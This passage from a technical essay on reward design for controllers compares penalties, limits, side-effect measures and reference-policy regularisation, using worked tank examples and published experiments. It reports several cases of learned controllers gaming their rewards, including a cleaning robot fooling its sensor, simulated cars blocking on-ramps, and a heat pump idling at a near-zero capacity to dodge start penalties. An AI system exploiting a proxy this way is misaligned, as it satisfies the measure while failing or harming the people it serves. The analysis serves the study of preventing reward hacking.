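| Proxy reward minus penalty | 23 | 0 | 2 |

The sensor could not distinguish the two policies, but only the penalised robot did any cleaning. It did not stop cheating altogether, though. Osei's totals give it a cost of 1 with no covering, so it ended the episode holding a patch. This is partly because the learner discounts by 0.95 per step, so a penalty of 2 at the last step weighs less than the point gained at pick-up if more than 13 steps separate them. Carrying the patch around is then better than leaving it on the floor, though still worse than delivering it.

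Other features of the experiment make it hard to credit the penalty with the whole improvement. The penalised robot trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500. Osei also supplied 20 demonstration episodes of cleaning without cheating, which made up half of every training batch, and describes them only for the penalised robot. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the robot's results fell back towards those of the unpenalised robot. The penalty made cheating less rewarding, but the demonstrations seem to have been needed to teach delivery. Osei reports no run that tests the penalty and the demonstrations separately, and trained and tested both robots on a single layout.

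The most serious objection is that Osei built the grid around the exploits and so knew them in advance. Engineers can reply that they usually learn of an exploit by watching a controller use it, then name the fault and train again. This reply is reasonable when the fault shows up in simulation and somebody is looking for it, but not when the fault first appears in the owner's cellar.

### How complete must the list be?

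Penalising unwanted results is harder when nobody can list them. Skalse and colleagues, who proved that a proxy avoids every reversal only in trivial cases, illustrate the effect of omissions with a robot that cleans three rooms. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen each have a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom never reverses a true preference between two sets of clean rooms, but one that rewards only the attic wrongly ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, the designer can leave things out as long as they matter less in total than any single thing included.

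This is somewhat reassuring for a designer who adds penalties one at a time, but it depends on the controller having only a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, some useful proxy differs from the true reward without ever reversing its ranking of two policies. The tank's sixteen deterministic rules are such a set. The guarantee fails once the controller may also choose actions at random, and considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not restore it.

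Skalse and colleagues also qualify their own result. Their definition counts a reversal in either direction, including policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. These are mostly harmless because training is unlikely to find them. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident. A designer should worry mainly about policies with a high proxy reward. Penalising each known exploit removes some of these but can't guarantee that none remain. For that guarantee, Skalse and colleagues would limit the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

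### Guessing what the designer left out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the designer's wishes instead of a complete statement of them. Their method starts with a range of possible true rewards and asks how likely each would have made the designer to write this particular proxy. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate:

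P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

The controller can see where the likely candidates disagree, and it plans to avoid those states.

For example, suppose an engineer develops the pump controller on a test tank too tall to overflow and rewards it only for water. Because nothing could spill, the engineer would have written the same reward whether or not spilling mattered, so the value of spilling stays very uncertain. When the controller moves to a short tank above a cellar, it keeps the water away from the brim, although its reward includes no penalty for flooding.

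The method relies on the assumption, stated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to truly good behaviour in the training environment. That assumption fails on the cylinder, because one-sided blowing appeared in the same simulation where the controller trained. The method would wrongly infer that a designer who rewarded only drag reduction, and got full-strength blowing, was content with the lift.

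A defender of inverse reward design can reply that designers check the training environment and that the method is for the places they can't check. This is fair, but it means that the method supplements the practice of naming known faults and can't replace it. The method can also make a controller too cautious, because a controller that avoids every uncertain state will avoid some good ones.

### Penalising side effects in general

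Another approach is to penalise large changes to the world, whatever they are. Victoria Krakovna, who also led the collection of specification gaming examples, and her colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. It counts how many states the controller has put out of its own reach, compared with a baseline:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(0, R_baseline(s) − R_now(s))

The sum runs over all N states, and R(s) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the controller can still reach state s.

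Suppose the tank's state also includes whether the cellar is dry or wet, and the controller can't dry it. The controller can then reach all eight states while the cellar is dry, but only the four with a wet cellar after a flood. If R is 1 for every reachable state and 0 for the rest, the flood brings a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5, and the half-time cycle brings none, without the designer having to specify that floods are bad.

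The designer did have to include the cellar in the state. If the state is only the water level, the pump can always return to any level, so a flood incurs no penalty. Supporters would answer that it is easier to list what the controller can affect than to judge every outcome in advance. That seems right for a tank, but less obviously so for a household robot.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, replaces the list of states with a set of other goals. The penalty is the change, whether a gain or a loss, in how well the controller could pursue each of those goals. This discourages the controller from gathering power it doesn't need as well as from breaking things.

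Both methods need a baseline, and each obvious choice has a drawback. If the baseline is the state at the start of the run, the controller is also penalised for changes it did not cause. When groundwater seeps into the cellar, for example, the controller has a reason to interfere, whether or not the owner wants it to.

Comparing the result with what would have happened if the controller had never acted removes that fault. But if the measure counts every difference, it can reward undoing good work. A pump controller that has been rewarded for saving a garden from drought could lower its penalty by letting the garden die afterwards. And once the cellar has flooded, it stays wet whatever the pump does, so the penalty gives the controller no further reason to stop pumping.

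The usual fix is to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the current situation. Past actions become part of the baseline, which removes the incentive to undo good work. But the controller is then penalised for the flood only once, when the cellar gets wet. A single penalty has no effect on a long-run average, so always-on would remain the best policy for the randomly leaking tank at any penalty weight. The comparison can also leave out delayed harm unless it extends far enough into the future.

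A reachability penalty would probably not have penalised the cylinder controller's one-sided blowing. The lift disappears soon after the jets stop, so the blowing makes no state permanently unreachable. An attainable utility penalty might have penalised it, but only if one of the other goals depended on sideways force.

### Staying close to a policy that works

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) needs no list because it starts from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than the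 one from Skalse and colleagues.

Whether an always-on pump counts as hacking depends on the reference it is compared with. In the tank without the random leak, with a penalty of 0.8 per spill, it counts as hacking if the reference is the half-time cycle, but not if the reference is a pump that never runs, because that is worth even less than always-on.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise departures from the reference policy, and they measure the departure by where a policy goes as well as by what it does. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that it spends in each state taking each action. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares two of these measures. It is the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times more often it does it than the reference, minus one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

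true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where r is the correlation and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. With r at 0.9 and a χ² of 1, for example, a proxy gain above 0.44 guarantees a true gain. The proof requires that the new policy never does anything the reference never does.

Tests of the idea used control tasks from earlier work on reward hacking. In a traffic simulator, the true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The learner raised average speed by having self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway clear while other drivers waited indefinitely. In a simulated pandemic, the proxy omitted the political cost of some lockdown decisions. In the last task, a controller gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy prioritises saving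 money on insulin, so it penalises the action itself.

| True reward (higher is better) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, staying close in actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, staying close in occupancy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

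The rows for staying close give the median of five training runs for the best variant of each kind. Training on the proxy alone gave very bad results in every task. Staying close to the reference policy in occupancy beat that policy in every task, and achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control but only about 21 percent in the pandemic task.

In the glucose task, a controller that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each decision stays close to it in its actions, but the shortfalls accumulate and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual states captures this change, which a penalty on unusual actions mostly misses.

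Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by comparing true rewards, but a designer who can't write down the true reward can't do this. Their formula for the strength uses the correlation r, which also can't be calculated without the true reward. However, the occupancy penalties worked over a wide range of strengths, so a rough guess may be enough.

In the tank example, suppose the reference policy is the controller that switches off only at level 3. It never spills, so the water reward and the true reward agree on everything it does. That makes r equal to 1, and the formula recommends a penalty of zero. The only protection left is the condition that the new controller must not do anything the reference never does, so it must not pump at level 3. Strictly enforcing that condition prevents the flood, but it also prevents any improvement that depends on an action the reference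 never tried.

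## Can a penalty weight be found, and does it carry over to new settings?

Anyone who adds a penalty to a reward has to choose its weight. Critics of such penalties say engineers can find a good weight only through repeated training runs, and must search again for each new machine. Supporters reply that the range of good weights is often wide, as it was for the on-time penalty λ in the randomly leaking tank.

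That range depends on how often the leak comes:

| Chance of a leak at each step | Always on is best | Off only at level 3 is best | Never on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | λ below 0.01 | 0.01 to 1.95 | above 1.95 |
| 1 in 10 | λ below 0.11 | 0.11 to 1.58 | above 1.58 |
| 3 in 10 | λ below 0.38 | 0.38 to 1.04 | above 1.04 |

Suppose an engineer tunes λ on a tank that rarely leaks, starting low and stopping at the first value that prevents flooding, say 0.05. On a second tank, which leaks one step in ten, that penalty is too small and the tank floods. A λ of 1.5 works on the second tank, but on a third, the leakiest, it keeps the pump off for good. A λ of 0.7 works on all three. An engineer who wants a weight that carries over should therefore look for the middle of the range that works, which takes more training runs than finding its edge.

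### Comfort and energy in unfamiliar buildings

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested prices against limits in the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one controller has to heat, cool and ventilate commercial buildings it has never encountered. Every five minutes it sets the airflow and heating for each zone of a building, along with the central equipment. Its score at each step, where lower is better, is

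0.6 × comfort loss + 0.2 × energy cost + 0.2 × carbon emissions

Comfort loss estimates the productivity that occupants lose when a zone leaves its comfort band. It grows in proportion to the deviation up to 5 degrees, and faster beyond that. The best policy depends only on the ratio between the weights, so dividing the comfort weight by ten has the same effect as multiplying the energy and carbon weights by ten.

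One experiment used model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model to predict the effect of each possible action and picks the best. This controller used a simple heat model and looked one step ahead. The version with a hard limit considered only actions that it predicted would keep every zone inside its band. The version with a penalty could choose any action, but each degree outside the band counted as much as w watts of energy use. The two versions were otherwise the same.

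The training set combined six buildings with five climates, for 30 days each. Chen and colleagues then generated 48 new buildings. The scores below are in thousandths.

| Controller | Comfort part, training | Energy and carbon part, training | Total, training | Total, 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0.16 | 8.34 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 100,000 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
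| Penalty, w = 10,000 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, w = 3,000 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty, w = 1,000 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

The heaviest penalty gives the same result as the hard limit, as the theory of exact penalties predicts for any weight above the shadow price. The lightest cuts energy use and carbon emissions by 44 percent, largely by sacrificing comfort, much as a pump never runs when the penalty on using it is too high.

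Chen and colleagues estimated the shadow price from two rows of the table. When w falls from 10,000 to 3,000, the comfort part of the score rises by 0.88, which is a 1.47 increase in comfort loss after dividing by its weight of 0.6. The energy and carbon part falls by 0.22. Each added unit of comfort loss therefore lowers the energy and carbon part by 0.22/1.47, or about 0.15. The weight on comfort loss is about four times that, so keeping the zones in their bands is well worth the extra energy and carbon.

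The penalty could be the better choice for an owner who cared less about comfort. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with smaller comfort weights, the penalty did better than the hard limit once the weight fell below 0.15. The best penalty was 1.8 percent better than the limit at a comfort weight of 0.06 and 28 percent better at 0.006. Giving up on comfort altogether would make sense only for an owner who valued it at less than a fortieth of the competition's weight, because between w = 3,000 and w = 1,000 each further unit of lost comfort saves only about 0.015.

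The best penalty weight on the training buildings, w = 10,000, beat the hard limit by 0.2 percent there but was 3.9 percent worse on the 48 new buildings. It lost more than 1 percent in only six of them. The loss was 11.6 percent in Phoenix and zero in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. Chen and colleagues explain that the shadow price varies with the building and the climate, so a weight that is high enough in one place may be too low in another. On the competition's hidden test buildings, however, the tuned penalty and the hard limit nearly tied, at 0.01184 and 0.01185.

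This is stronger evidence against fine tuning than against penalties. Tuning gained 0.2 percent in the original setting and risked a much larger loss in others, while a weight of 100,000 carried over perfectly. A supporter of limits can reasonably reply that a penalty this heavy is effectively a limit, and that a limit needs no weight. As with the tank's spill penalty, an excessive weight is harmless only because it applies to the unwanted result itself.

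### When the controller has to learn

The model-based controller could work out the best action under any weight. A learner has to discover it, and the weight also affects how well that goes. Chen and colleagues trained controllers with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in three ways:

- With a fixed penalty, the reward was the competition's score, with its comfort weight of 0.6.
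- With an adapted penalty, a multiplier on the comfort part started at 1 and rose whenever discomfort in training exceeded a threshold.
- With projection, the heat model replaced each action by the nearest one that it predicted would keep the zone in its band.

The table gives the total loss per step in thousandths, with the comfort loss in brackets.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Adapted penalty | Projection |
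|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection led early because its learner never had to discover how to keep people comfortable. After about 1.3 million steps it began to waste energy. Chen and colleagues could not establish why, but they suggest that the algorithm may have attributed results to the policy's own action when they came from the action that replaced it. The adapted penalty ended well ahead, and the fixed penalty never reliably kept the zones in their bands.

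These are averages of three runs up to 400,000 steps and two after that, tested on four building-and-climate pairs for a week each. The results of individual runs overlapped at 400,000 steps, so the later ranking depends on very few runs.

The fixed penalty's failure is surprising because its weight was about four times the shadow price. The best policy under that reward does keep the zones comfortable, so the problem must be in training. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the learning signal was too weak. All the zones share a single reward at each step, which dilutes the effect of one cold room, and the rising multiplier amplifies that effect.

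This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. A larger multiplier makes discomfort count for more against energy, but it doesn't identify which zone caused the discomfort. Chen and colleagues report no run with a heavier fixed weight. By the end of training, the multiplier had climbed to 50 in one run and 61 in the other, which puts the comfort weight at 30 or more, about 200 times the shadow price. A fixed weight of that size might have worked too. The experiment does show that a weight can be high enough to make the right policy optimal but too low for a learner to find that policy.

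All three learned controllers also performed much worse than the best available controllers. On the hidden test buildings, the learned controller with the adapted penalty had a loss of 0.0354, about three times that of either model-based controller.

### A usable range on a spacecraft

Heavy weights can hold a learner back as well. Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, trained controllers for a simulated craft that steers with two flaps and a set of thrusters as it falls through the atmosphere. At each step the controller earns up to 1 for holding the commanded angles, minus a control cost:

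thruster weight × (thrust ÷ maximum thrust)² + flap weight × (change in flap command ÷ maximum change)²

There are two flap terms of this kind, for moving the flaps together and in opposite directions, and both have the same weight.

Flap weights from 0.03 to 0.2 reduced flap movement without making the craft less accurate. This nearly sevenfold range seems wide, but learning slowed towards the top of it. The learner usually needed 250,000 to 600,000 training steps before it could follow the whole descent, but about a million at a weight of 0.2 and 2.2 million at 0.5. An engineer who judged each weight after 600,000 steps would have rejected 0.2, although it eventually gives a good controller.

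For the thrusters, raising the weight to 1 reduced both thruster use and the errors in the craft's angles, so there was no trade-off over that range. Above about 1, the learner could not follow the whole descent even after 2.5 million steps. At a weight of 1, the penalty for full thrust already cancels the entire reward for a perfect step, which may be why heavier weights made learning hard. Fabisch and colleagues trained only one controller for each setting, so the edges of both ranges are approximate.

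Fabisch and colleagues also trained controllers on craft with varied mass, balance and flap response. Across 100 test conditions, the three purely learned controllers completed 98 to 100 percent of the descents, compared with 79 percent for the conventional controller, though they used their flaps and thrusters more. One reward therefore worked for a family of vehicles, provided that training covered the family. They did not look for the best weight for each vehicle, so the loss in performance from sharing one is unknown.

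### Reading a trade-off curve

An engineer can train a controller at each of several penalty weights and plot actuator use against performance. Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) published the numbers for such a curve in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded a four-legged robot for matching a commanded velocity and penalised the power lost to heat and friction in its motors. The figures come from simulated runs at the top forward speed of 1.5 metres per second. The last column, calculated from their results, is the power saved since the previous row divided by the accuracy lost.

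| Weight on power | Power (watts) | Velocity error (m/s) | Watts saved per extra 0.01 m/s of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 | |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 0.083 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the slope of the curve, the rate at which the robot can exchange accuracy for power. Saving the first 4 watts adds little error. Power falls from 17.7 to 13.7 watts while the error, by Aractingi and colleagues' measure, rises from 7.9 to 9.2 percent. After that, most savings add about five times as much error per watt. An engineer with no firm view of what a watt is worth might choose a weight of 1, where the curve bends. Aractingi and colleagues found weights of 3 and 4 attractive because those weights save more than 30 percent of the power.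 Both choices are reasonable, since battery life matters more for a robot on a long patrol than for one that has to keep pace with a person.

Some controllers are a poor choice whatever the owner prefers. Aractingi and colleagues also trained the robot with the more usual penalties on joint torque, velocity and acceleration. With these, the robot used 15.5 watts and had an error of 0.122 metres per second, both worse than for the controller with a weight of 1. They report only one setting of those three penalties, so a better setting may exist.

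The curve can also show results that a weighted sum would miss. The points for weights 2 and 3 lie slightly above a straight line between the points for 1 and 4. A robot that split its time equally between the weight-1 and weight-4 controllers would average 11.95 watts and an error of 0.1185, a little better on both measures than the weight-2 controller. If the reward were simply a weighted sum of power and velocity error, a perfect learner would never choose the points for 2 or 3. Training probably produced them because the actual reward has a curved velocity term and several other penalties, and because learners are imperfect.

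This dent is at most about half a watt deep. The velocity error at each weight varies by far more than the gaps between neighbouring points, so the dent could be noise. Larger gaps occur, as with the Minitaur robot that either stood still or walked fast until Bohez and colleagues capped its speed reward. If the wanted result lies inside a real gap, searching more finely for the weight wastes time, and the engineer needs a limit, a differently shaped reward or a controller that alternates.

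### How people choose weights

Few designers seem to draw such curves before they settle on a weight. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) asked the teams behind published driving controllers how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had trained a controller, looked at how it drove, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Fabisch and colleagues describe a similar process for their spacecraft. They started every control weight at 0.001, raised it in steps to 1, and tried and dropped several other penalties along the way. They ran their systematic sweep after the main experiments.

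A weight chosen this way may suit only the algorithm that the designer used. Booth and colleagues call a reward with this problem overfit. They tested thousands of rewards on a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water, and ranked them by how long each one kept the agent fed. When they changed the learning rate, the discount rate or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old. The task was the same throughout, so a weight may fail to carry over even when the machine doesn't change.

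Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a similar grid world. Of these, 68 percent overfit their reward to their algorithm or its settings. 53 percent wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one, even though the world was only a few squares wide. The experts tended to judge each step on its own, whereas the learner adds up rewards over time. In the tank without the random leak, a step of pumping at a λ of 1.5 looks like a loss when judged alone, yet the best policy keeps pumping.

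Knox and colleagues propose a way to check a weight without any training, by working out what gambles it implies. Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a crash. Taking the trip is then worth as much as staying parked when

p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−90) = 0

which gives p = 0.9. This reward approves of any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. To demand fewer than one crash in a million trips, the designer would have to subtract about 10 million for a crash.

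Knox and colleagues were able to apply this kind of test to nine published rewards. Seven gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes hardly matter, but the others were meant for driving research. A heavier crash penalty might teach the learner never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a lighter penalty than the task calls for and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

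The same check is easy for the pump. A λ of 0.2 means the owner would run the pump for up to five steps to gain one more step with water, and most owners could say whether that sounds right.

Better feedback also seems to help designers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. The practitioners were given 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. All of them could see the total reward that their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total, so agreement on 12 of 15 pairs gives 0.6.

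Controllers trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63 percent of the time for the group with the score and 20 percent for the group without it. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of that difference is very uncertain. The work was tedious for both groups, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without. Muslimani and colleagues later trained reward models directly on such preferences, so people don't have to adjust weights but still have to compare landings.

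Language models can now adjust the weights too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains controllers on it, reviews the results and revises the code. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later revisions mainly changed the coefficients, with diminishing returns. One resulting controller, for a robot that scratches a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's main reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Searching for weights faster does not prevent this if the score used to guide the search leaves out how hard the robot presses.

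### Watts, kilojoules and money

A designer can remove some of the guesswork by expressing every term in the same unit. Aractingi and colleagues found a single penalty in watts easier to tune than three separate weights on torque, velocity and acceleration. The energy-based rewards of Plisnier and colleagues and of Xia and colleagues have no weight to tune.

For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the reward in money. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was 11.6 million dollars per statistical life. Other harms are harder to price, such as the fine, lost time or prison that can follow from breaking a traffic law, or a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving controller trained on such a reward. They also warn that adding up costs may be a mistake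 if success means arriving without a crash, since extra progress can't make up for a collision.

A common unit helps most when the weight is an actual price. If a step of pumping uses electricity worth 0.2 rewards to the owner, then λ should be 0.2 in every tank, however often it leaks, even though the pump will rightly behave differently from tank to tank. Chen and colleagues instead needed a weight that produced a particular result, keeping zones in their comfort bands, and the weight that does this depends on the building and the weather.

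Setting λ to the true price of electricity may not produce the behaviour the engineer wants. With λ at 0.2, always-on is still the best policy for the tank that leaks on three steps in ten, and the cellar floods. Raising λ to 0.5 would stop the flood, but it would overstate the cost of electricity, and the engineer might have to change λ again for the next tank. The engineer could instead add the cost of a flooded cellar to the reward and keep λ at the true price.

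## Do penalties produce useless behaviour of their own?

A penalty is part of the reward, so a controller can game it by avoiding it in a way the engineer didn't intend. For example, a heavy start penalty led the controller to keep the pump running all the time. Such gaming usually comes from a flaw in how the engineer defined the penalty. A learner may also stop using the actuator altogether, even when the penalty is well defined, if its early trials bring penalties long before any reward.

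### A heat pump that never switched off

Each start wears a heat pump's compressor, but most learned heating controllers are trained with nothing to discourage starts. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), who also tested the jerk penalty, penalised each start. They used a house from BOPTEST, a collection of simulated buildings for comparing controllers. According to IBPSA's *Test Cases*, part of the BOPTEST documentation, it is a family home in Brussels, 12 by 16 metres, with underfloor heating and a 15-kilowatt variable-output heat pump.

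Every 15 minutes, the controller sets the compressor's capacity to a number between 0 (off) and 1 (full). The reward for that step is minus the sum of three terms, all with a weight of 1:

discomfort (kelvin-hours) + electricity (euros) + wear (euros)

One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort band for one hour. For the wear term, Ahmed and colleagues divided the price of a replacement compressor, about €2,000, by the 150,000 starts it should last, which gives €0.0133 per start. Starts less than an hour apart incur a surcharge.

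The wear penalty applies only when the compressor switches from off to on, so the controller can avoid it by never running the compressor or by never stopping it. The discomfort term rules out never running. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort over two weeks without heating in the same simulated house, though with somewhat different comfort bands. Never stopping is how an inverter-driven heat pump is meant to work, since it follows the demand for heat by varying the compressor's speed instead of switching on and off.

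Ahmed and colleagues trained one controller with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and another with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that gives a bonus for varied actions. Both had the same reward, observations and network sizes, and each trained for five million steps on a fast approximation of the house. The table shows how they did in BOPTEST itself, over two weeks of peak heating demand and two weeks of typical demand.

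| Period | Controller | Starts per day | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Electricity cost (€ per m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Built-in | 1.07 | 8.4 | 0.909 |
| Peak | SAC | 0 | 0.8 | 1.013 |
| Peak | PPO | 4.29 | 6.9 | 0.631 |
| Typical | Built-in | 1.50 | 9.4 | 0.413 |
| Typical | SAC | 0 | 6.3 | 0.631 |
| Typical | PPO | 2.64 | 9.1 | 0.255 |

The SAC controller never switched off in either period. The PPO controller was off for 61 percent of steps in the peak period and 82 percent in the typical one, went up to full power in between, and started more often than the built-in controller. In the peak period, the SAC controller cut discomfort by 91 percent and raised the electricity cost by about 11 percent. In the typical period, it cut discomfort by only a third and raised the cost by 53 percent.

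### A good controller or a loophole?

In this experiment, any capacity above 0.001 counts as "on". Ahmed and colleagues call that threshold permissive and suggest that a stricter test would use the lowest capacity a real inverter can sustain, which they put at 10 to 20 percent. In the peak period, SAC's commands ranged from 0.007 to 0.93 and averaged 0.287. In the typical period, the commands went as low as 0.001 and averaged 0.098, so the controller probably spent much of that period at capacities real equipment can't sustain.

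A capacity of 0.001 corresponds to about 15 watts of heat, much less than one person gives off. In the model that Liebeskind and colleagues used for this house, the heat pump's fan and circulation pump draw 531 watts whenever the compressor is on. If they ran for the whole two weeks, they would use 178 kilowatt-hours, a third of the electricity that SAC's policy used in the typical period. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the higher electricity use to extra heat, but part of it may have come from running the fan and pump while the heat pump produced almost no heat.

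They also calculate that avoiding starts saves more than it costs. In the peak period, SAC's policy avoided 15 starts, which they estimate saved €0.20 in wear and used an extra €0.10 of electricity. However, IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation* defines BOPTEST's cost figure per square metre of floor. For a house of 192 square metres, the extra electricity therefore costs about €20, a hundred times the saving in wear. The energy figures support this reading. If the 3.9 kilowatt-hours listed for SAC were the total for the house, they would not run the fan and pump for even eight hours.

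The charge of only €0.0133 suggests that starts hardly matter here. At the built-in controller's 1.5 starts a day, a compressor would take more than 270 years to use up its 150,000 starts. An owner might well pay €20 for a warmer house, but not to reduce wear on the compressor.

The confusion over units also makes it hard to tell which algorithm did better on the reward. The formula for the electricity term multiplies the heat pump's total power by the tariff, which gives the bill for the whole house. Without the surcharge for starts in quick succession, the three terms then add up to about 195 for SAC in the peak period, 183 for the built-in controller and 129 for PPO, where lower is better. PPO's frequent starts would then be a sensible response to a charge of just over a cent, and SAC would have missed the better policy. If the training code used the cost per square metre instead, the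 totals are 1.8 for SAC, 9.5 for the built-in controller and 8.3 for PPO, and SAC clearly did better.

Ahmed and colleagues credit SAC's bonus for varied actions with keeping the compressor away from the extremes. They may be right, but they report no repeat runs and no run without the wear penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty affected either policy.

Another possible explanation is the software Ahmed and colleagues used, Stable Baselines3. According to its *Policy Networks* page, the library clips PPO's actions to the permitted range but squashes SAC's through a smooth function, the hyperbolic tangent. If the range is 0 to 1, clipping turns every raw output of 0 or below into exactly "off". With squashing, the raw output has to fall below about −3.45 before the capacity drops under 0.001. Raffin (2025), in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, notes that clipping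 can produce too many PPO actions at the ends of the range, and that PPO usually draws its first actions from a bell curve centred near 0 with a standard deviation of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, clipping would turn about half of those actions into "off" and about a sixth into full power.

Training PPO with squashed actions would be a simple way to test this explanation. Another reason for caution about differences between the algorithms is that Ahmed and colleagues gave both the same learning rate and discount rate, which may have suited one better than the other. Liebeskind and colleagues studied the same house but tuned SAC and another learning algorithm, DDPG, separately for each comfort weight. At the largest weight in their main comparison, the two learners and a model-based controller differed by at most 2 percent in energy use, though the study did not test PPO or count starts.

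SAC's policy therefore seems to be partly good control and partly the use of a loophole in the simulator. In the peak period, the house needed heat most of the time, and running a compressor steadily at around 30 percent would make sense on real equipment. In the typical period, the policy seems to have kept a compressor nominally running when switching it off would have been cheaper. An engineer could close the loophole by making the simulator treat every command below the machine's minimum capacity as off. The controller would then have to either produce a useful amount of heat or switch off and take the penalty for the next start.

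### How a learner gives up

A learner can end up doing nothing for two reasons. The first is that doing nothing may be the best policy under the reward, as it was for the tank when the on-time penalty exceeded 2. Liebeskind and colleagues found the same in their house, where the model-based controller never heated when the weight on comfort was 0.07 or less and began to heat somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11. Raising the weight on comfort or lowering the weight on energy fixes this.

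The other possibility is that a better policy exists and the learner never finds it. This can happen in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a standard benchmark in which a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a goal on the right-hand hill. At full throttle, its engine has only 60 percent of the force needed to hold it on the steepest part of the slope, so it can't drive straight up and has to back up the left-hand hill first to gain momentum. Each step brings a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the throttle, which ranges from −1 to 1. Reaching the goal earns 100, and an unsuccessful attempt ends after 999 steps.

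| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Full throttle, goal never reached | −99.9 |
| Random throttle, goal never reached | about −33 |
| No throttle | 0 |
| Full throttle, goal reached on step 999 | 0.1 |
| Full throttle, goal reached on step 200 | 80 |

Even the slowest possible success gets 0.1 more reward than standing still. The reward ranks the policies correctly, so a learner that could try them all would learn to drive. But a learner that has not yet found the goal has seen only the outcomes in the first three rows, where using less throttle gives a higher reward. Using less throttle also makes it less likely to reach the goal. Driving at random gets a higher average reward than standing still only if roughly a third of the attempts succeed.

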